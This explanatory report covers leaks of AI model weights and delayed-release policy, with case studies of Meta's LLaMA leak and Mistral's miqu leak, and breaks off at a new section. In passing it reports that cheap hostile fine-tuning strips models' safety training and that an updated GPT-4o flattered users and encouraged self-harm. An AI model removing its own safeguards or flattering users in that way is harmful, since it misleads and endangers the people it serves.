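# Weight leaks and the enforcement of delayed AI model release

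## What is a delayed release, and why does a leak end it?

In a delayed release, the developer of an AI model waits, or widens access in steps, before publishing the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. A large language model has billions of weights, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has those files can modify the model and run it on their own machines without the developer's knowledge. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Meta, the French company Mistral and several Chinese companies publish models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed.

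Developers can let people use a model before they publish it, or without ever publishing it. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the host's machines, and users send questions over the network and get answers back. Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude uses them this way. Under gated access, the developer gives copies of the weights to approved people or organisations, often academic researchers, usually on terms that forbid them to pass the copies on. The developer may choose its users in both cases, but only gated access creates another copy of the weights with each new user.

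A staged release gives access to one group at a time, for example company staff, then users of the hosted model, then approved researchers, and ends with publication of the weights. A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before a developer may publish the weights. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI ran a short staged release in July 2026. It released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the full weights on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, an article in a trade publication for legal and security professionals.

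### What the wait is meant to buy

A developer loses control of its model once it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Governments face the same limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That demand could work because Anthropic hosted the model.

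Anyone who has the leaked weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Many of the protections on a hosted model are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and someone running the model at home can leave them off. Other protections come from the training itself, and can be removed by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences checked by independent testers withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its defences.

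So the developer has reason to do its testing and repairs before releasing the weights. During a period of hosted access, it can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans in response. It can also offer fine-tuning as a hosted service and observe how outsiders modify the model, which gives some preview of what people will do with the weights later.

A delayed release also gives defenders time. If a model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, the makers of that software want to find and patch the flaws before attackers have the same tool. The secrecy only needs to last until the patches are in place.

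A leak during the delay is therefore worse than release on the planned date. The public gets the model as it was when someone copied it, with any faults that testers had not yet found or the developer had not yet fixed. The developer can keep improving its own copy, but later fixes won't reach the leaked one.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with 65 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), each stored in 2 bytes, fills 130 gigabytes. Network speeds are measured in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so the file is 1,040 gigabits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second moves it in 1,040 seconds, a little over 17 minutes. Kimi K3, among the largest published models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ComplexDiscovery gives the size of its files as about 1.56 terabytes. That is about 12,480 gigabits, which would take about three and a half hours to move on the same connection.

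| Connection speed | 65-billion-parameter model (130 GB) | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 2 hours 53 minutes | 34 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 17 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | under 2 minutes | 21 minutes |

K3 is smaller on disk than its parameter count suggests. At 2 bytes each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes, but the published files average about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot must store most of them at low precision. This is called quantisation, and it shrinks the file but usually reduces quality somewhat. Someone could do the same to the 65-billion-parameter model to copy it faster. At half a byte per parameter, it would take up 32.5 gigabytes, transfer in just over four minutes and fit easily on a cheap memory stick.

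Running a model is harder than copying it. To run K3 at a useful speed, a machine has to keep roughly all 1.56 terabytes in fast memory, and few people own such a machine. This limits who can use a leaked model this large, but it does little to limit who can spread it, because everyone who downloads a copy can share it.

### Leak, theft, early publication, access breach

People use the word "leak" for several events that have different consequences for a delay.

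A leak, in the strict sense, is the publication of a model's weights by someone without the developer's permission. The standard example is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023 while Meta was giving copies to approved researchers. Nobody can reverse a leak. Websites can take the files down, which makes the model harder to find, but Casper and colleagues write that there is "no reliable way" to stop people using and sharing existing copies.

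If a thief steals a model's weights but does not publish them, the delay still holds against everyone else, and testing can continue. For example, an intelligence service might break into a developer's network, copy the weights and run them secretly in its own data centre. The delay has then failed against that service, and defenders may be preparing for an attacker who already has the model. The developer cannot undo the theft, because it cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy. The thief can also leak the weights at any time.

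In an early publication, the developer itself releases the weights before it is allowed to or before it is ready. An engineer might set a folder on a model-sharing site to "public" a week too soon, or a company might decide that it has waited long enough. The developer can sometimes reverse a mistake like the engineer's if it notices and removes the files before anyone finishes downloading them. The table above gives a rough idea of download times, which may be shorter than a meeting for a model of moderate size.

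An access breach is unauthorised use of a hosted model by somebody who never gets the weights. In a disputed accusation on 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had secretly "distilled" Anthropic's model Fable on an industrial scale, meaning that it had trained K3 on Fable's answers. A Moonshot executive had denied such charges the day before, and ComplexDiscovery notes that several researchers doubted there had been time for it. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot obtained many answers but no weights, and Anthropic could end the access by closing the accounts. An access breach is the only one of these events that the host can reliably stop after it has begun, though the host cannot take back answers that the intruder has already saved.

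### Which delays governments have considered

Compulsory staged release has appeared in US policy papers since at least July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, reported on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could serve harmful ends as well as useful ones. The agency set out three broad options: restrict the weights; monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond; or accept and even promote openness. The chapter on the first option, NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, includes a mandated staged release, in which the developer would have to widen access gradually while evaluating the effects of each step. A government agency might also have to approve the model's licence before the weights were released.

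NTIA took the idea from a public comment by Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk. Barrett wanted developers to begin with secured or structured access (in practice, usually hosted access) and to withhold the weights until no substantial harm had emerged "over a sufficient time period". Even then, they should publish the weights only with "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management". Barrett set no fixed date for release, which makes sense as risk management because time alone does not make a dangerous model safe. But the developer then has to guard the weights for as long as the doubts last, and a longer wait leaves more time for a copy to get out.

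NTIA listed serious drawbacks to restrictions. Restrictions would make models harder for outsiders to examine, slow safety research and perhaps push talent abroad. Some commenters held that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. If other countries did not restrict their own developers, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. NTIA did not list leaks among these drawbacks. It recommended that the government gather evidence and hold off on immediate restrictions.

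The United States has since adopted a much weaker measure. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this based on classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. A draft of the order reportedly set the limit at 90 days.

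The 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, although many summaries describe it as a wait before public release. The government helps to choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order sets no interval between that release and public release. It also rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence or preclearance for publishing a model. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates.

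The Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer may decline to take part in the voluntary review, that the criteria may be too narrow, or that the review may be too short. It also warned that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order calls for protection against insiders and intruders during the review, but doesn't specify whether "access" means a connection to a hosted model or a copy of the weights. The difference matters a great deal because a government office that receives a copy becomes another place from which the weights can leak. WilmerHale expected companies to negotiate the handling of weights case by case.

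### The exemption for open weights

The White House finished the framework at the start of August 2026 and previewed it to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so outsiders know only what people who were briefed have told them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three of those people told POLITICO the vetting would not apply to open-weight models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, though the last two terms are not clearly defined. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by US companies. Officials at the preview said they were considering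 whether to include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

If these accounts are right, the framework delays closed models for 30 days but lets open-weight models go straight to the public. The delay would therefore apply to hosted models, which the host can withdraw if release proves to be a mistake, and not to open-weight models, whose release can't be reversed.

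One argument for the exemption, noted by Dahlkamp and colleagues, was that open models did not yet match the top US systems. In addition, 77 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, had just signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. The first argument was already weakening by late July, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 about three points behind the strongest closed model on its index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

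Little has changed in public since August. On 9 September, more than 25 groups from left and right, with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) among the lead signers, asked the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the people with the most at stake in the exemption had the least chance to read it.

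On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, took part. But such commitments concern how a company supervises itself, and a company can keep all of them and still publish weights whenever it chooses. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make the Accord binding. Two weeks after the signing, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still could not establish which models the August framework covers. The August reports of an exemption remain the best public evidence on that question.

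### Who is bound and who can break the delay

NTIA's staged release, Barrett's condition and the 30-day review all apply to the developer, which either would have to wait or agrees to. But anyone who can copy the weights during a delay, here called a holder, can end it by uploading them publicly. Holders may include the developer's engineers, administrators at the company that rents it computers, researchers with gated access, customers who run the model on their own servers, outside testers and government reviewers. An intruder who gets into any of their machines becomes a holder too. Even if the developer follows the rule exactly, one holder among several hundred could end the delay on its third day with a 17-minute upload. The questions are whether a rule that binds the developer can be enforced against every holder, and how much a delay is worth if it cannot.

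## How did Meta's LLaMA weights leak in March 2023?

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. About a week later, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link that let anyone download the weights. This was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

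Many people wanted the files because LLaMA was small for its quality. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a hosted model, but people could run LLaMA on machines they owned or rented. LLaMA was also a "raw" model, which continued whatever text a user typed. Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation or refuse harmful requests.

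### Who could get the weights

Meta gated access to LLaMA. It said in its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), that it would judge applications case by case. Academic researchers, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations could apply from anywhere in the world.

According to *LLaMA*, the instructions Meta published with the model's code, applicants had to fill in a Google form. If Meta approved them, it emailed them a signed URL, a web address containing a code that the server accepts as permission to download. They pasted this link into Meta's short download script. The script replaced an asterisk in the link with the name of each file in turn, so a single link could fetch all four models.

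Approved users also had to accept Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which gave them a personal, revocable right to use the software for non-commercial research. They could not sublicense it or use it for military or surveillance purposes, among others.

The licence's terms on sharing copies were looser than the application process suggests. A researcher could "distribute" the software for their own non-commercial research, as long as they included the licence with each copy. A public upload to 4chan seems unlikely to count as the uploader's own research, and Meta called such uploads unauthorised when it asked websites to take them down. But no clause required researchers to keep the files secret, store them securely or report a loss, and the definition of "software" did not mention weights. Someone could also accept the licence on behalf of an employer, so one approval might give a whole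 organisation access to the files.

### The torrent

The leaker used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to one another. There is no central server to shut down, and the file stays available as long as someone is sharing a complete copy. A "torrent" is the small file the software uses to identify which pieces to fetch.

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* traced the torrent to a user called "llamanon", who posted it in a long-running 4chan thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. The magazine dated the post to the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time, but other reports, including The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, dated it to Friday 3 March.

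Somebody then opened a "pull request", a proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. The request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", offered the torrent link as an alternative to Meta's application form. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request on a public project, so this required no help from inside Meta, but visitors to Meta's page could find the leaked files through it. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison was still directing readers to this "cheeky pull request" in his instructions *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reported that the leaker had also filed the pull request, but nobody has confirmed this.

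The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that the leaked version matched the one Meta distributed. Meta refused to tell the outlet whether the files were authentic or where they came from.

### Downloading the leak from Meta's own servers

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023), described the next two days in an interview with The Verge and later published the transcript. Presser started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and found a working download link in one of the files that had already arrived. It was apparently the link Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser used it to download the models at up to 220 megabytes per second and was experimenting with them within about half an hour.

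Presser then publicized the link. Meta disabled it within two hours, at around 2 a.m. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a copy on a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. The announcement of the download had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and Presser guessed that thousands of people had used it.

The evidence supports most of the account. The four models have 118 billion parameters in total, which at 2 bytes per parameter should take up about 236 gigabytes. The notes to *llama-dl*, the download program that Presser posted, give a total of 235 gigabytes and a download time of 19 minutes and 21 seconds. That is 202 megabytes per second, close to the speed Presser claimed. Presser also opened the downloaded files in BitTorrent software, which checks every piece against a code stored in the torrent before sharing it. The software began sharing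 at once, so the files from the link were identical to those in the torrent. The leaker's mistake is also plausible given Meta's delivery method, because anyone who shared their whole download folder would have shared the script with the link still in it.

According to the notes, the torrent would take about 6 hours, not 16. Both figures may be right, since a torrent speeds up as more people share it. Meta has not publicly confirmed that the link was its own, but the link's sudden closure soon after Presser's announcement is consistent with that.

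Meta's download link still worked on 4 March, at least a day after the torrent appeared, and it worked for strangers on other machines. Meta therefore had not limited it to one download or tied it to the approved person's computer. Stricter limits on the link would have slowed the spread over that weekend, but they could not have removed the copy already in the torrent.

### Could Meta tell who leaked it?

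The public does not know who llamanon is. Presser thought the leaker was an outsider whom Meta had approved and sent a link, not a Meta employee. An approved person might instead have passed the link or the files to someone else, who posted them.

Presser thought Meta could find out whose link was in the torrent by searching its records. This assumed that Meta had generated a separate link for each person, which Presser did not know. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaked model contained a unique identifier designed to catch leakers. This was probably the same link, which was in a script that came with the weights. A more careful leaker could have deleted it.

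There is no sign that the weights carried a fingerprint, a hidden mark identifying the recipient of a particular copy. Presser's test cannot settle the matter, because the files from the torrent and the link probably both came from the leaker's account and would have carried the same mark. Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with an official copy, which is better evidence. A GitHub user called KASR (2023), in *platform independent script to verify sha256 checksums*, also wrote a tool that checked people's LLaMA files against one list of checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. An approved researcher's individually marked copy would have failed that check, but this is weaker evidence because many of the tool's users may have had the leaked copy.

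On this evidence, Meta could trace its download links but probably not copies of the weights. It may have identified the leaker privately, but it has not announced a name or a punishment.

### Meta's answer and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The company would continue to share LLaMA only with selected researchers, according to *Llama drama as Meta's mega language model leaks*, a report in The Register. Meta also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies.

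By then the application process mostly held back people who were willing to follow it. Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, even though anybody could download the original model.

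On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that access to a full model allows kinds of research that a closed system does not, but said that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They also complained that Meta seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment, and that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

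The senators gave Meta nine days to answer. They asked how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what safeguards it had used or considered to keep the weights from spreading. They also asked whether it had considered offering hosted access or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's own machines, and when it considered full copies necessary.

The number of approved researchers is not public, so nobody outside Meta can say what share of them leaked the weights. The number matters for a delayed release because each additional holder makes an early leak more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights before the release date. With 100 holders, the chance that nobody leaks is about 90 per cent (0.999^100). With 1,000 holders, it falls to about 37 per cent. A model can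 therefore leak even if almost everyone Meta approves is trustworthy.

### What people built within weeks

Presser recalled that the consensus on Twitter at first was that the leaked LLaMA model was bad. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the choice of words too random and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. After changing them, Presser found the largest version close to GPT-3. This was one user's impression, not a measurement, but outsiders had improved the model's output within days without retraining it.

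The need for expensive hardware shrank almost as quickly. Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, had told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" and that most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that runs LLaMA on ordinary computers. Willison used it to run the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory.

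Quantisation made much of this possible. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 33-billion-parameter model takes up about 65 gigabytes. By 5 April, the programmer Justine Tunney (2023) had reported that a quantised version needed only 20 gigabytes and ran comfortably on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory. The largest model still needed stronger hardware, but users could rent it. A user quoted in the notes to *llama-dl* reported running the model on a single rented Nvidia A100 chip for $1.50 an hour.

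People also modified LLaMA. The Stanford team built Alpaca from the smallest version, and took its public chatbot down in March over hosting costs and safety concerns. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot for the messaging service Discord, where users prompted it to produce hate speech. Other developers fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Vicuna. On 19 April, less than seven weeks after the leak, Willison (2023) was trying out LLaVA, which combined Vicuna with a model that interprets images.

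Some of these projects would probably have appeared without the leak. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said that he had downloaded his copy legitimately. University researchers could apply to Meta for theirs, and Willison's instructions gave readers both the application form and the torrent. But the leak allowed many more people to use llama.cpp or modify the model without asking Meta first.

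### Which safeguard failed

Meta had set no date for a general release of LLaMA and had not said that it would ever publish the weights, so the leak did not break a waiting period. Meta also had not promised to use the time before a wider release for testing or repairs. But if a 30-day wait had begun with the announcement, the leak would have ended it after about a week.

The failure was in how Meta distributed the model. It gave full copies to a large and widely scattered group, and after the download only a licence restrained each holder from uploading the files publicly. As far as anyone knows, no one broke into Meta's network. The company's server sent the files, as designed, to a person Meta had approved or to someone using that person's link.

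Meta easily cancelled the download link, but Presser and others already had the files. The case is therefore strong evidence against giving out copies widely during a delay, but much weaker evidence about a delay in which the weights never leave the developer's machines.

Biderman expected the leak to damage trust between companies and academics, and to make people more reluctant to release models. But on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 on less restrictive terms. According to the instructions in Meta's *Llama 2*, people still had to request access and received a signed link, but individuals and businesses of all sizes could now apply. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allowed them to redistribute the weights and, in most cases, use them commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody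 could use the model to improve a competing language model.

Once the licence allowed people to share copies, leaking the weights would have made little difference. Meta released later Llama models on similar terms, and its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many other companies that host or distribute them. It is unclear whether the leak contributed to this policy. The senators had already noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

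The original LLaMA never received such a licence. A copy of its smallest version, *llama-7b*, is still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a notice that only people Meta has approved should use it.

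## How did a Mistral model leak through a customer in January 2024?

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous account called miqudev uploaded a language model named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. Somebody, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan that day, according to VentureBeat. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an employee of one of its customers.

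The uploader, miqudev, said very little about the model. In the original description, Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, miqudev called it the "first model in the potential series" and told users to write prompts in Mistral's format, but did not say who had trained it.

The upload, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, contained three quantised versions of the same model, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. The model has about 69 billion parameters, so the largest file uses between five and six bits for each. At the usual 2 bytes per parameter, the model would take up 138 gigabytes. The largest file takes about six and a half minutes to transfer over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

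### Guessing where it came from

Users quickly suspected Mistral. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". But on 30 January AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a digest of AI chat groups, still described users as split over whether the model was a leaked copy of Mistral Medium or a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. Mistral Medium was the company's best model at the time, and Mistral offered it only as a hosted service.

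A user called Nexesenex looked for clues in the files and published the results on Hugging Face in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*. One clue was a setting that affects how a model tracks the position of words in a long text. This setting is usually 10,000 in Llama 2 models, but it was 1,000,000 in miqu. Miqu could also handle texts of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), eight times the limit of the ordinary Llama 2.

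CodeLlama, Meta's version of Llama 2 for programming, also used the higher setting, so Nexesenex checked whether miqu was a CodeLlama model. But the 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama came out after miqu and was much worse at ordinary tasks. Its smallest version scored 35 per cent on a set of difficult school science questions, while the smallest version of miqu scored 56 per cent. Miqu predicted ordinary text about as well as Llama 2 and answered questions better, as a fine-tuned Llama 2 might. It also wrote good French, which suggested a French developer.

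These clues made a connection with Mistral plausible but could not prove it. Anyone can train a model to use Mistral's prompt format, and a model trained on Mistral's answers might pick up their style. Nexesenex's test results for miqu date from 29 January, before Mensch's confirmation, but Nexesenex kept editing the page until at least March, so some of the reasoning may have been written after the confirmation.

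### What Mensch said

Mensch posted the confirmation on X on 31 January, according to a copy of the post in TechBriefly (2024). He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, because it wanted to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". The main stage of training ended on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023.

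Mensch did not say that the model was Mistral Medium, but the headline of AI News' next report on miqu, *Model*, called it an "early Mistral-medium checkpoint", meaning a copy saved earlier in training. The two models may well be related, since users noticed that they answered in similar ways, but Mensch's post establishes only that Mistral had trained the leaked model and had since made better ones.

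A year later, researchers at Stanford University confirmed part of this account from the weights alone. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units whose order doesn't affect the output. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason for two separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions. If a developer continues training an existing model, each unit usually stays in its place and still resembles the original.

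The researchers matched every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measured how closely the matches followed the original order. From this they calculated how likely such a result would be if the models had been trained separately. In a trial on 21 models, the method identified every related pair, including those involving a descendant of Llama 2 that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that miqu derives from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

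Someone could hide a model's ancestry from this test by shuffling the units, but Zhu and colleagues also devised a test that still works after shuffling. The miqu result supports Mensch's account of how Mistral made the model, but it cannot show who did the retraining or who uploaded the files.

### How good it was, and how it spread

Miqu was among the best downloadable models in early 2024. AI News reported that it scored 74 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics, and 84.5 on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model understands emotions in a conversation. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, on most measures in early tests by users. It also beat Mistral Medium on some measures, and only GPT-4 did better on one benchmark.

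These tests were informal, but another user's results agree with the MMLU score. 152334H reported in *miqu-1-70b-sf* that the model scored 74.0 per cent with no sample questions in the prompt and 75.5 per cent with five. The leaked copy therefore performed well despite quantisation, though the original may have been somewhat better.

152334H had also expanded the largest leaked file to 2 bytes per parameter. This could not restore the lost precision, but it let people fine-tune the model with standard tools. Others made the model smaller, and by mid-February Nexesenex had tested a version that could run on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. That version scored about 78 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, compared with about 86 per cent for the smallest file miqudev had uploaded.

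Some users also "merged" miqu, combining its weights with those of another model or rearranging them. The user wolfram built a 103-billion-parameter model by stacking three overlapping sections of miqu. 152334H later added a licence that banned merging, but admitted that it could not apply to copies people already had, according to the Hugging Face discussion *Performance*. Users could also go back to miqudev's files and expand them again. Hugging Face eventually listed 25 fine-tuned models and 50 merges based on 152334H's copy.

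### Mistral asked for credit

Mistral does not appear to have asked Hugging Face to remove the model. Mensch instead proposed a change to miqudev's description of it, with the note "Might consider attribution". The press treated this as a joke, but miqudev seems to have accepted the change, since the model's page records it under both names. The files were still on Hugging Face a year later.

In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked for the leaked files to be removed, arguing that leaks would discourage companies from sharing models on the site. Others replied that they would upload the model again or share it by torrent. By then, removing the files would probably have achieved little.

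Mistral has not explained its restraint. Some users believed that nobody can hold copyright in weights and that Mistral therefore had no legal right to demand removal. A commenter on Hugging Face thought it would cost Mistral less to build a better model than to sue everyone who used this one. The simplest explanation is that the model was old and Mistral had little to lose. Mensch ended the post by promising further progress, so the leak also gave the company a chance to advertise its next model.

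Mensch did not name the customer or the employee. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported no penalty for either, and none is publicly known. The customer may have disciplined or dismissed the employee, or Mistral may have ended the contract, without announcing it.

Many users credited Mistral. On the page for *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, which was still online in August 2026, the user wolfram names Mistral as the source of the original model, recommends Mistral's newer official models and states that the weights are leaked.

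### Did Mistral leak it on purpose?

Before Mensch's post, some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. The company had a habit of releasing models without explanation. On 8 December 2023, it posted a bare torrent link to Mixtral on Twitter and published a full description only three days later, as Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts*. An unexplained upload of a strong model with Mistral's prompt format looked like another such release.

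The confirmation did not convince everyone. A user in the *Performance* discussion suggested that miqu might be a merge of other recent models, "leaked" to attract attention. The Stanford test does not rule this out, because a merge of models descended from Llama 2 would also appear related to Llama 2.

Still, a deliberate leak seems unlikely. Mistral had released Mixtral under its own name, so it didn't need an anonymous account to get attention. Mensch's story was also awkward for a company that sells models to businesses, because he said that a customer's employee had been able to take the weights and that Mistral had built the product on a competitor's model. On the other hand, Mistral gained publicity and lost only an old model. It has published no evidence, such as the watermark or the customer's name, that would let outsiders check Mensch's story.

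No rule required Mistral to keep this model private, so the company had nothing to evade. A developer legally required to delay a release would have a stronger motive to stage a leak, and a law imposing such a delay would have to account for this.

### Comparison with LLaMA

In both cases the developer handed out complete copies of a model and someone passed one on.

| | LLaMA, March 2023 | miqu-1-70b, January 2024 |
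|---|---|---|
| Holders outside the company | Approved researchers around the world; number unknown | Staff of "a few selected customers"; number unknown |
| Contract | Published licence for non-commercial research | Terms not public |
| Marking | Download links that Meta could probably trace; no sign of marks in the weights | A watermark, according to Mensch |
| Time to leak | About a week after the announcement | About four months after the main training ended |
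| What leaked | Four new models at full precision | One old model, quantised |
| Response | Takedown requests; no leaker named | Request for credit; a customer's employee blamed but not named |

Mistral chose far fewer recipients than Meta seems to have done, but many people at each customer may have had access to the model. If five companies each let 40 people reach the files, there are 200 holders. If each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, as in the earlier example, the chance that nobody does is about 82 per cent. Counting only the five companies would give a misleading 99.5 per cent. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that it had not insisted on strict controls.

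In McKinsey's interview *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch said that Mistral licensed its weights to customers so that their technical staff could modify them. Hosted access would have limited such changes, but it would have kept the files away from the customer's employees. There is no public sign that Mistral Medium, which customers used over the network, also leaked.

Approved LLaMA researchers had accepted Meta's licence themselves, whereas Mistral's agreement was presumably with the customer. The customer had a business relationship to protect, but the employee who uploaded the files may never have seen the terms. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether they required the customer to restrict access, keep records or report a leak.

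The watermark did not deter the employee, but Mistral was in a better position than Meta to find the source of its leak. A watermark in the weights travels with the file, unlike the download link that came with LLaMA. If Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently, this would explain how Mensch could blame a customer within three days. But Mensch did not say that it had, and the watermark may have identified only Mistral. The company could also have recognised a version that it had given to just one customer, or the customer could have admitted the leak.

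It is hard to compare how long the models took to leak because Mistral has not said when it gave the customer its model. The customer may have had it for months or only for days before the leak.

Mistral had also announced no plan to publish the model and had already moved on to better ones, so the leak did not cut short any testing or release anything Mistral was still preparing. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often models leak during a delay. Mistral and its customer may have guarded an old model less carefully than they would a new one, which would make a leak during a real delay less likely, but a new model would also have been more tempting to leak.

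## By what other routes have models come out early, and which delays held?

LLaMA and miqu leaked after their developers gave complete copies to outsiders. Other models came out early after a developer's mistake or a break-in, and in one case because two companies that had worked on a model disagreed about publishing it. Some delays lasted as long as the developer intended.

### Stable Diffusion's research preview

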